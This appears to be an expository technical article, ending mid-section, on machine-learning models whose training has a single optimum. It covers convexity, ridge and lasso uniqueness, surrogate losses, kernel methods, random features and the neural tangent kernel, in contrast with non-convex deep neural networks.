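# Learning Models with a Single Optimum: Convex Alternatives to Deep Neural Networks and What They Can Express

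## What it means for training to have a single optimum

A single-optimum model is one whose training problem has one best solution, which an algorithm can reach from any starting point. Linear regression with a small penalty on its weights is a simple example. Deep neural networks, which today's language and image systems use, lack this property. Two training runs on the same data start from different random weights and may produce different models. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that the outcome can be highly sensitive to the starting point and to the details of the optimiser. With a single-optimum model, the data and the objective determine the result, which is useful to anyone who must audit the model or predict its behaviour. However, requiring a single optimum limits what the model can learn.

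*Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes machine learning as searching over programs instead of writing one. The programmer supplies a template with blanks, a set of examples, a way of scoring, and a procedure for filling in the blanks. In linear regression on one variable, the template is y = ax + b and the blanks are a and b. These blanks are the model's weights, and here a formula gives their best values without any search. A neural network is a larger template. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes every sum through a non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Nobody has a formula for a neural network's best weights, so training uses gradient descent, which starts with random weights, works out which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes those changes, and repeats.

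What the procedure minimises is the training objective. Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, write it in the usual form,

minimise over θ: ℓ(f(X), y) + R(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, f(X) for the model's predictions on the training inputs, y for the correct answers, ℓ for a loss that measures the disagreement between the two, and R for a penalty on large weights. The commonest penalty is the ridge penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which people who train networks call weight decay.

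### Convex, strictly convex, strongly convex

A function f is convex if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v).

Geometrically, the line segment between any two points on the graph lies on or above the graph. If the inequality is strict whenever u ≠ v and 0 < λ < 1, the function is strictly convex.

Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) proves this in a few lines. Suppose u is a local minimum, so no nearby point is lower, but some distant point v is. At a fraction λ of the way from u to v, convexity puts the function at or below (1 − λ)f(u) + λf(v), which is less than f(u) however small λ is. There are then lower points arbitrarily close to u, which contradicts the assumption that u is a local minimum. An algorithm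 that descends until it reaches a local minimum has therefore found the function's lowest value.

A minimum found by training on a convex loss may not be the only one. If two different points both minimise a convex function, so does every point on the line segment between them, so the function has no minimiser, exactly one, or infinitely many. A strictly convex function has at most one, because the midpoint of two minimisers would have a lower value than either, which is impossible. It may still have none. For example, eˣ is strictly convex and gets closer to zero as x decreases, but never reaches it.

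Strong convexity closes that gap. A differentiable function is strongly convex if, for some μ > 0 and all u and v,

f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u) + (μ/2)‖v − u‖²,

so that it curves upward at least as fast as a fixed quadratic. Such a function has exactly one minimiser. An equivalent definition, which *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) uses, needs no derivatives: f is strongly convex if it is still convex after one subtracts (μ/2)‖u‖² from it. Read backwards, this is a recipe. Add a ridge penalty to any convex objective and the sum is strongly convex. The function eˣ has no minimum; eˣ + 0.01x² has exactly one.

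A convex problem can still be slow to solve. Bandeira and colleagues point out that it may have exponentially many constraints, in which case even checking whether a candidate satisfies them can be hard. The definition of a single-optimum model therefore has to require that the optimum be reachable as well as unique.

### Unique what, and convex in what?

"The solution is unique" can mean three things. The optimal value may be unique, which is true of any problem with a minimum. The fitted function may be unique, so that all optimal models make the same predictions. Finally, the weights themselves may be unique.

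In least squares, the optimal predictions on the training data can be unique even when the weights are not. Training minimises ½‖Aw − y‖², where the matrix A has one row per training example and one column per feature. Setting the gradient to zero gives AᵀAw = Aᵀy, which means that Aw is the perpendicular projection of y onto the space spanned by the columns of A. This projection is unique, so all optimal weights give the same predictions on the training data. Bandeira and colleagues show that the weights are unique only if no column is a linear combination of the others.

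Suppose a dataset has the same temperature reading in two columns, and the best prediction is twice the temperature. Weights of 2 and 0 give this prediction, as do 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. These three models agree on the training data but give different predictions if a sensor fails and the columns no longer match, and the training data provide no basis for preferring one model. Adding a small ridge penalty makes the solution unique, with weights very close to 1 and 1. A claim that the fitted function is unique must therefore specify the inputs for which it holds, and drawing conclusions from the weights requires the weights themselves to be unique.

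Convexity needs a similar rider: convex as a function of what? An objective may be convex in the model's predictions, or in its weights, and the trained model may or may not be convex in its inputs. Much confusion about neural networks comes from sliding between these. Take cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. A network gives a score z_k to each class k, and the loss on an example of class c is

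log(Σ exp z_k) − z_c,

which is a convex function of the scores. If the scores are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression, the loss is convex in the weights too, because a straight line in the space of weights maps to a straight line in the space of scores. Put a hidden layer in between and the line bends, and the guarantee goes with it.

The loss can be non-convex even without a non-linear activation. Laurent and von Brecht (2017) observe in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* that the loss of a network that only multiplies matrices is convex with one layer but not with two. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, give the smallest example, a network with one weight in each of two layers and the objective (vw − 1)². The loss is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a convex function could be no higher than zero at the midpoint, (0, 0),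 but the loss there is 1. The loss is non-convex because both weights can vary; if v is fixed at a nonzero value, the loss is a parabola in w. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) credits Baldi and Hornik with proving in 1989 that the squared loss of a two-layer linear network is convex in each layer's weights when the other layer is fixed.

Convexity in the inputs is separate from convexity in the weights. Fitting a cubic curve by least squares is convex in the weights, but the resulting curve need not be convex in x. Input-convex classifiers have scores that are convex in x, which helps in proving that small changes to an input cannot flip the answer, but their training is as non-convex as any other network's. Network training can also be made convex by optimising over something other than the weights. Zeger and Pilanci list formulations that are convex in the network's outputs,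 in a probability distribution over its weights, or in a new set of variables from which an optimal network can be rebuilt.

### Why hidden units break convexity

A short symmetry argument shows that the problem in the example (vw − 1)² is general.

Take a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x),

where σ is the ReLU or some other fixed function. Exchange two of the units, each taking its incoming weights w and its outgoing weight a along with it. The sum has the same terms in another order, so the network computes the same function and has the same loss. A ridge penalty doesn't notice the exchange either. If all the units within each hidden layer differ, the number of equivalent settings is the product of the factorials of the layers' widths, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) records. A single hidden layer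 of ten units has 3,628,800 of them; a layer of a hundred has about 10¹⁵⁸.

Suppose the objective were convex in the weights. Averaging the weights of an optimal network over all m! orderings of its units gives a network in which every unit has the same incoming weights (the mean of the originals) and the same outgoing weight. By convexity, the objective at this average is no higher than the average of the objectives over the orderings, which all equal the optimum, so the averaged network is also optimal. But its m identical units compute the same function as one unit with m times the outgoing weight. A convex objective would therefore imply that a second, different hidden unit never helps. So if the best network beats every network of identical units, the objective cannot be convex. The optimal weights cannot be unique either, since exchanging two units that differ gives another optimum.

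For example, two ReLU units represent the absolute value exactly: |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Their incoming weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives a second network that computes the same function, but averaging the two networks' weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere. No other network of identical units can represent |x| either, because its output can only rise or only fall as x increases, while |x| falls from 1 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0 and then rises back to 1.

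Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, states the averaging argument for any finite group of symmetries: if a strictly convex function is unchanged by all of them, so is its minimum. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't rule out convexity. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, give the example of ½‖z‖², which is convex and unchanged by every rotation. Its minimum is at the origin, which rotations leave fixed. Symmetry conflicts with convexity only when the symmetric point isn't a good enough solution, which is almost always the case for a network that has to perform a task.

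Networks have other symmetries besides these exchanges. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number, such as 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so each network belongs to a continuous family of equivalent networks. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar freedom in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture of current language models, where one can multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in another. Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale ReLU units, because the penalty is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size. It does not remove the exchanges or the rotations in attention, because they leave the sum of squared weights unchanged.

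Ten million relabelled copies of one function are, for practical purposes, one function, so this multiplicity matters only if separate training runs differ by more than a relabelling. From 2016 into the 2020s, researchers studied whether they do. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports their conjecture that, once the hidden units are re-aligned, a straight line of low loss connects any two solutions that gradient descent finds, and says that experiments by Ainsworth and colleagues largely confirmed it. This is only partly reassuring, because two networks with equally low loss on the training data can still disagree about a new input, as the two-column temperature models did.

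### Non-convex problems without bad minima

Some non-convex problems have no bad local minima for training to get stuck in. For example, the gradient of (vw − 1)² is zero only where vw = 1, which is optimal, and at the origin, which is a saddle point, where the function decreases in some directions and increases in others.

The same goes for deep linear networks in general. Laurent and von Brecht prove that every local minimum is global for any convex, differentiable loss, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output layer. They treat the loss as a convex function of the product of all the weight matrices. At a local minimum, the gradient with respect to that product, multiplied by the other layers, is zero. If the lower layers lose no information, the gradient itself must be zero, so the product is a global minimum by convexity. If they do lose information, one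 can slightly change the upper layers in the directions that the lower layers map to zero. This leaves the product unchanged, so each altered network is also a local minimum, and comparing the conditions at all of them again forces the gradient to be zero. The proof needs the loss to be differentiable, and they construct a two-layer linear network with a convex but non-differentiable loss that has a bad local minimum.

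Matrix completion, the task of filling in a low-rank table from some of its entries, is a more useful case. *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) shows that every local minimum of the usual non-convex objective is global and recovers the correct table, so gradient descent succeeds from an arbitrary starting point. The table's factors are not unique, but the table itself is, which provides most of the benefit of a single optimum. Zhang and colleagues collect a family of such problems, in which the local minima are all symmetric copies of the true answer and the objective curves downward in the directions that break the symmetry. They note that the theorems hold only for particular problems under restrictive assumptions. Convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for easy global optimisation.

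Ordinary neural networks lack the guarantee that every local minimum is a global one. Even a single ReLU unit can fail. With the objective (1 − v·max(0, w))² and w = −1, the unit outputs zero, small changes to the weights make no difference, and the loss stays at 1 when it could be 0. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that for sigmoid networks of any width, given at least three distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are labels that produce a sub-optimal local minimum. This overturned a claim that the field had accepted for years. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) establishes that such minima exist for almost all datasets. However, they don't necessarily trap gradient descent. Under suitable conditions wide networks have no bad valleys, meaning no enclosed low region without a global minimum in it, and in practice large networks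 often do reach the lowest possible training loss. The open question about a trained network is therefore less often whether it reached a global minimum than which one it reached.

### Three senses of expressiveness

Deep linear networks also show that a model can be easy to train but limited in what it can express, since they can compute only linear functions. How much a single-optimum model gives up depends on what "expressive" means, and the word has at least three uses. These correspond roughly to representation, generalisation and optimisation, the three parts into which Sun and colleagues divide the theory of learning.

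A model can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it. A large enough neural network can approximate virtually any function, but this standard is too easy to set neural networks apart. Linear regression on enough powers and products of the inputs can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and its training problem is convex.

Learning from few examples is a separate problem, and it gets harder as the input dimension grows. Bandeira and colleagues note that 100 evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01, while a five-dimensional cube needs 10¹⁰ points for the same spacing. A model that predicts well only near its training examples may never get enough data to find the target, even if it can represent it perfectly. A model needs far fewer examples if it can discover that only one or two directions in the input matter.

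The last concerns what a model can learn in feasible time. Cotra raises the possibility that a network capable of some difficult task exists, but gradient descent is astronomically unlikely to find its weights. Zeger and Pilanci cite a proof that training a two-layer ReLU network to its global optimum, without a penalty, is NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in the worst case. Convex training avoids bad local minima, but it can require too many features to be feasible. Using all products of up to three inputs gives 176,851 features for 100 inputs, and more than 500 trillion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

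## Regression, additive models and kernels on fixed features

The most direct way to keep a training problem convex is to choose the features before looking at the labels and to train only the weights on them. A feature map φ turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the model's score is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w·φ(x).

The feature map can be arbitrarily non-linear, with entries such as squares, logarithms, products or word counts. As in logistic regression, a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in w, and a ridge penalty makes the minimiser unique. Much of classical statistics and machine learning consists of models of this form.

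### Ridge regression

Let A be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the n training examples. Ridge regression minimises

½‖Aw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ > 0.

Setting the gradient to zero gives Aᵀ(Aw − y) + λw = 0, or

(AᵀA + λI)w = Aᵀy.

For any nonzero vector v, vᵀ(AᵀA + λI)v = ‖Av‖² + λ‖v‖² > 0, so AᵀA + λI is invertible and w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy is the only solution. Bandeira and colleagues point out that this holds whatever the rank of A, so it covers duplicated columns and models with more features than examples. Training means solving one linear system, with no starting point or step size to choose.

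The singular value decomposition splits the data into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the examples vary along it. In each direction, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient by σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with σ² = 100 keeps 99% of its coefficient and a direction with σ² = 0.01 keeps 1%. The penalty thus acts mainly on combinations of features about which the data carry little information. Bandeira and colleagues derive the same factor from a Bayesian argument. If the noise has variance s² and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², the most probable weights are the ridge solution with λ = s²/τ². Where the data leave the weights undetermined, the solution is therefore unique only because of the prior belief that they are near zero.

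Ridge regression has a single optimum once λ is fixed, but the training objective does not determine λ. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation. They shuffle the examples, divide them into five or ten parts, and leave out each part in turn, fitting the model with each candidate λ on the other parts and measuring the error on the part left out. They keep the λ with the lowest average error. Because the shuffle is random, two analysts with the same data can choose different values of λ and get different models, so anyone who wants to reproduce a model needs its λ as well as the data.

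### Other losses and penalties

Changing the loss, the penalty or the features gives the other standard models. For the two classifiers below, logistic regression and the support vector machine, the labels y are +1 or −1.

| Model | Objective | When the minimiser is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | ½‖Aw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖² | Always, for λ > 0 |
| Logistic regression | Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖w‖² | Always, for λ > 0. For λ = 0, only if no nonzero w gives yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ 0 on every example |
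| Support vector machine | Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b)) + (λ/2)‖w‖² | w always, for λ > 0; the intercept b not always |
| Lasso | ½‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖₁ | If the columns of A are in general position |
| Generalised additive model | ½Σᵢ(yᵢ − b − Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ))² + Σⱼ λⱼ∫fⱼ″(t)² dt | If every λⱼ > 0, each fⱼ averages zero over the data, and no centred input is a linear combination of the others |

The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is zero when an example's label times its score is at least 1 and grows linearly as that product falls below 1. Its penalty usually leaves out the intercept b, so models that classify differently can be equally optimal. Take two examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and λ = 10. The optimal w is 0.2, and every b between −0.8 and 0.8 is optimal with it, because moving b lowers one example's loss by exactly as much as it raises the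 other's. With b = 0 the model classifies both examples correctly. With b = 0.5 the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the model classifies both examples as positive and gets one wrong, at the same value of the objective. Penalising b as well makes b = 0 the only optimal value.

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up, so an analyst can plot them one at a time. Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, commonly splines, so the model is still linear in its weights. The penalty discourages curvature but leaves two things undetermined. First, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so each curve is required to average zero. Second, a straight line has no curvature, so the penalty doesn't limit the linear parts of the curves, and the data must determine them as in ordinary regression.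 The data can't do this if one input is an exact linear function of another. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2018) includes a similar requirement among its conditions for a different family of penalties: no nonzero change to the weights may leave both the predictions and the penalised quantities unchanged.

The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, ‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ|wⱼ|, instead of the sum of their squares as in ridge regression. Many of the optimal weights are then exactly zero, so fitting the model also selects features. Zeger and Pilanci describe the lasso as a convex substitute for penalising the number of nonzero weights directly, which is NP-hard. They also describe the group lasso, which penalises the Euclidean norm of each block of weights and so sets whole blocks to zero. In an additive model with one block for each input's curve, this removes whole inputs.

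### Many optima, or none

The lasso objective is convex but not always strictly convex, and duplicated columns show the consequence. In the earlier example of a duplicated temperature column, the target is twice the readings a. Predictions depend only on the sum s = w₁ + w₂, so if ‖a‖² = 10 and λ = 1 the lasso minimises

5(2 − s)² + |w₁| + |w₂|.

For a given positive s, the penalty has its smallest value, s, whenever neither weight is negative. The best sum solves −10(2 − s) + 1 = 0, which gives s = 1.9. The weights (1.9, 0), (0, 1.9), (0.95, 0.95) and every other nonnegative pair that sums to 1.9 are equally good and produce the same fitted values. Ridge regression with the same λ has a single solution, w₁ = w₂ = 20/21, or about 0.95. Exchanging the two columns leaves the problem unchanged, so it must also leave a unique solution unchanged, which means the two weights must be equal.

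Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, proves that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all solutions give the same fitted values on the training data. The fitted values must be the same by the midpoint argument for strictly convex functions, because the squared loss is strictly convex in them. Two solutions also cannot give the same feature weights of opposite sign, which does happen in least squares with more features than examples. But they can select different features. Tibshirani ran two algorithms on one problem with five examples and ten features; the first gave the fourth feature a weight of 0.497 and the second gave it zero, so someone using the models to learn which features matter would have drawn opposite conclusions about that feature.

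Tibshirani's sufficient condition for uniqueness is that the columns of A be in general position, meaning that for any k below n, an affine subspace of dimension k contains at most k + 1 of the columns and their negatives, not counting a column together with its own negative. Features drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one, however many there are. Discrete features, such as yes-or-no answers and counts, are common in practice and may not satisfy it. For those cases, Tibshirani shows how to use linear programming to compute each feature's lowest and highest weight across all solutions. An analyst can then see which features have zero weight in some solutions but not in others.

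General position is sufficient for a unique lasso solution but not necessary. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a case with two examples and four features, whose columns are (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The first two columns are identical, yet the solution is unique for every y and every λ > 0. At a solution, no feature's inner product with the residual can exceed λ in size, and only features that reach λ can have nonzero weight. Here, whenever the first two columns reach λ, the third or fourth exceeds it. The duplicates therefore always have zero weight, so there is no weight to divide between them.

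Unpenalised logistic regression can have no minimiser. With one feature and two examples, x = 1 labelled +1 and x = −1 labelled −1, the loss is 2 log(1 + e⁻ʷ). It is 0.63 at w = 1, 0.013 at w = 5 and 0.00009 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows without ever reaching zero. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, note that the logistic and exponential losses have no minimiser on any data that a linear classifier separates perfectly, because scaling up a separating weight vector lowers the loss on every example.

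In more than one dimension, this can affect the classifier, even though the classifier depends only on the sign of the score. The weights grow without limit while their direction converges, and Long and Servedio cite work showing that different algorithms lead to markedly different limiting classifiers. The result therefore depends on the choice of algorithm, although the objective is convex. A ridge penalty fixes this too. For example, adding 0.05w² to the loss above gives it a unique minimum at about w = 2.13.

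### Convex losses stand in for the error count

People who train a classifier usually care about how often it is wrong. The error on each example is a step function of the margin y·f(x), which is positive when the score f(x) has the correct sign. A step function is not convex, and minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable for many classes of model. Logistic regression, the SVM and boosting methods (which build a classifier by adding up many simple ones) instead minimise a convex function φ of the margin, called a surrogate loss.

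*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows exactly when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the errors. The loss must be classification-calibrated, which means that for an input whose label is positive with probability η ≠ ½, a score with the wrong sign always has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. A convex loss φ has this property if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The exponential, logistic and hinge losses all have it. A loss equal to e⁻²ᶻ for negative margins and e⁻ᶻ for positive ones is convex and decreasing, but it is not calibrated because it has a kink at zero. Under this loss, if an input is positive with probability 0.4, the expected loss is lowest at a score of zero, which leaves the class undecided although negative is the better guess.

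For calibrated losses they prove a bound that holds for every classifier f and every distribution of the data:

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*.

Here R(f) is the error rate, R\* is the lowest error rate of any function, R_φ(f) is the expected surrogate loss and R_φ\* is its lowest value over all functions. The function ψ(θ) depends on the loss and equals θ for the hinge, θ² for the squared hinge and 1 − √(1 − θ²) for the exponential loss. An expected surrogate loss within 0.01 of its lowest value therefore guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best for the hinge, 10 points for the squared hinge and about 14 for the exponential. Getting within 0.01 is harder for some of these losses than for others.

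In this bound, R_φ\* is the lowest surrogate loss over all functions, not just linear ones. If no function in the model class comes close to that loss, the right-hand side stays large and the bound guarantees little. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) make the same point about the consistency results that followed from this work, which assume that the class is rich enough to contain a best classifier.

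*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) shows that minimising a convex loss on noisy labels can give a poor linear classifier even when another linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly. The dataset has four examples in the plane, all labelled positive: (1, 0), (γ, 5γ), and two copies of (γ, −γ), for a small positive number γ. The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four correctly. Each label is then flipped with a fixed probability between zero and one half. For any such probability, and any loss that is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, slopes downward at zero and tends to zero for large margins, there is a γ for which the linear classifier that minimises the loss on the noisy data misclassifies both copies of (γ, −γ), which make up half of the clean data. Stopping the training early, or limiting the sum of the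 absolute weights, does not prevent the failure.

In logistic regression with one label in ten flipped and γ = 0.02, the expected loss on a single example is lowest at a score of log 9, or about 2.2. Above that, raising the score adds more expected loss from flipped labels than it removes from correct ones. A first weight of 2.2 gives (1, 0) its ideal score but leaves the other three examples at 0.04. Increasing the second weight raises the score of (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it lowers the score of each copy of (γ, −γ), so the optimal second weight is large. The optimal weights are about 2.45 and 9.27, and the scores are 2.45 for (1, 0), 0.98 for (γ, 5γ) and −0.14 for the two copies. These weights minimise the expected loss on the noisy data but misclassify both copies, so for this model class a lower loss does not mean fewer errors.

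Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model class causes this failure, whereas hundreds of papers had concluded that convex losses can't handle noise. The best prediction on the noisy data is a probability of 0.9 for every example, which classifies all of them correctly, but a linear function through the origin can't give the same score to (1, 0) and to points near the origin. The paper extends the negative result to a wider set of losses. It also presents a boosting algorithm that works with several kinds of model, and proves that with decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers the algorithm learns the best predictor on this data at any noise level below one half, using the same convex losses. This diagnosis fits the arithmetic above, since adding a constant feature to the logistic regression would allow a score of 2.2 everywhere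 and fix the problem here.

Looking for a more robust convex loss is less promising. With a limit on the length of w, random label flips do not change the minimiser of the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z for a margin z. But Long and Servedio's 2021 note constructs a linearly separable dataset of three points on which this minimiser is wrong half the time, even without noise. This can happen because increasing an example's margin lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the example is already classified correctly. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so their construction does not show that such failures are common.

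### From features to kernels

Adding features lets a linear model express more functions. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), with inputs x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 or −1 and a label of +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. No function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b has the right sign on all four inputs, because f(1, 1) and f(−1, −1) would both have to be positive and f(1, −1) and f(−1, 1) both negative, but each pair adds up to 2b. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature solves the problem, with a weight of 1 on the product and the other weights and b set to 0.

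Somebody had to know that this product was the one to add. Including every product avoids the need to know, but the number of features explodes. Kernels get round the computational part of that difficulty. A kernel is a similarity function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of two feature vectors,

k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′),

and it is often far cheaper to compute than the features are. For two inputs, multiplying out (x·x′)² gives

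x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′²,

which is the inner product of the feature vectors (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and (x₁′², √2·x₁′x₂′, x₂′²). Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, give the general rule: (x·x′)ᵖ is an inner product over all products of p inputs, and (x·x′ + c)ᵖ with c > 0 covers all products of up to p inputs. For the colour photograph with its more than 500 trillion products, the cubic kernel takes only about 150,000 multiplications.

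We can also choose a kernel k directly, without first choosing features. For any n inputs, let K be the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If k is symmetric and cᵀKc ≥ 0 for every choice of inputs and every vector c, then k has a feature map, possibly with infinitely many features. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) has infinitely many. Sums and products of kernels are also kernels, which makes new kernels easy to design. Adding up one kernel per input gives an additive model, and Hofmann and colleagues describe a family, the ANOVA kernels, in which one setting fixes how many inputs can interact at a time. Kernels also work on inputs that aren't vectors. For example, researchers have used kernels that compare strings by their shared substrings to predict the function of proteins from their sequences.

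Training with infinitely many features sounds impossible, and the representer theorem explains why it isn't. Consider any objective made of a loss on the training predictions plus an increasing function of ‖w‖. Split w into a part that is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on any training prediction, but by Pythagoras' theorem it makes w longer. An optimal w therefore has no perpendicular part, and the optimal function is

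f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x).

The representer theorem reduces fitting a kernel model to finding n coefficients, one per training example, however many features there are. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the theorem does not rule out several local minima, which requires a convex loss.

With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the result is kernel ridge regression, and the solution follows from the one for ordinary ridge regression. Since (AᵀA + λI)Aᵀ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + λI), the ridge weights are also w = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The matrix AAᵀ contains the inner products of the training examples' features, so it is K, and the coefficients solve

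(K + λI)α = y.

K + λI is invertible for the same reason as before, so this linear system has exactly one solution. For XOR with the kernel (x·x′)² and λ = 1, each entry of K is 4 if the two inputs are equal or opposite and 0 otherwise. The solution is α = 1/9 for each of the two positive examples and −1/9 for each of the two negative ones. The fitted function is f(x) = (8/9)x₁x₂, even though no one explicitly specified the product x₁x₂ as a feature.

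A large coefficient αᵢ is not by itself evidence that the model depends on example i more than on a similar example. The linear system has a single solution, and so does the underlying problem of finding the best function, but several sets of coefficients may describe that function. In the XOR example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same features, so moving all of the weight from one to the other does not change f.

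### What universality promises

A polynomial kernel of fixed degree can represent only polynomials of that degree. Universal kernels do not have this limit. A kernel is universal if, on any closed and bounded region, functions of the form Σαᵢk(xᵢ, x) can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy at every point. Hofmann and colleagues report Steinwart's result that a kernel that is a power series in x·x′ is universal if every coefficient is strictly positive. The kernel exp(x·x′/σ²) meets this condition, and the Gaussian kernel is also universal. Steinwart also proved that SVMs with universal kernels are consistent, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows.

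Using fixed features therefore doesn't limit what a model can represent. But universality only guarantees that an approximation exists. It doesn't bound the number of terms in the sum, the size of the coefficients, or the number of examples needed to find them. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a broad class of kernels, the number of examples needed grows as a power of the input dimension.

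A universal kernel can also be poorly matched to its inputs. Hofmann and colleagues observe that rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the values of the Gaussian and polynomial kernels unchanged. A model trained with these kernels would do as well on scrambled photographs as on real ones, so it makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. Kernels that compare patches of an image use some of this information, but the kernel's designer has to supply it.

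### Cost and random features

Solving kernel ridge regression directly requires storing the n² entries of K and performing a number of operations proportional to n³. For 60,000 examples, the matrix takes about 29 gigabytes in double precision. For a million examples, it takes 8 terabytes, and solving the system takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

Computing the kernel matrix's entries can take most of the computing time. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) used kernels derived from convolutional networks, the standard networks for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. The slowest kernel compares every pixel position in one image with every position in the other, which amounts to a matrix with 60 million rows and columns, and typically took about 1,200 hours of GPU time. Precision was also a problem. The variance in some directions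 of feature space is so small that rounding errors exceed it, and in single precision these kernels became unreliable at around 10,000 examples. Even though the optimum is unique, computing it requires enough numerical precision.

Random features are the usual way to reduce the cost. They work for kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, and rest on Bochner's theorem, which implies that such a kernel, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, is an average of waves:

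k(x, x′) = E[cos(ω·(x − x′))],

where the frequency vector ω follows a probability distribution that depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, that distribution is itself Gaussian. To approximate the average, draw D frequencies ω₁, …, ω_D and random shifts b₁, …, b_D between 0 and 2π, and use the features

√(2/D)·cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The inner product of two such feature vectors equals k(x, x′) on average, with a typical error proportional to 1/√D. Ordinary ridge regression on the D features then takes time proportional to nD². With a million examples and 10,000 features, that means about 10¹⁴ operations instead of 10¹⁸, and AᵀA has 100 million entries, compared with a trillion in K.

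The training problem still has a single optimum for a given draw of features, but a new draw gives a different model. The differences shrink as D grows, and the models approach the exact kernel solution. At any practical D, though, one must record the random seed as well as λ to reproduce the result.

The random features can also be ReLU units, max(0, wᵢ·x) with random wᵢ, instead of cosines. The model is then a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, and the objective is convex in them.

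### Very wide networks

A network that trains all its layers can also behave like a kernel method if it is wide enough. Write the network's output as f(x; θ) and its random starting weights as θ₀. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ. It is a linear model with fixed features, namely the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀), of which there is one for every weight in the network. The kernel that belongs to these features,

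k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

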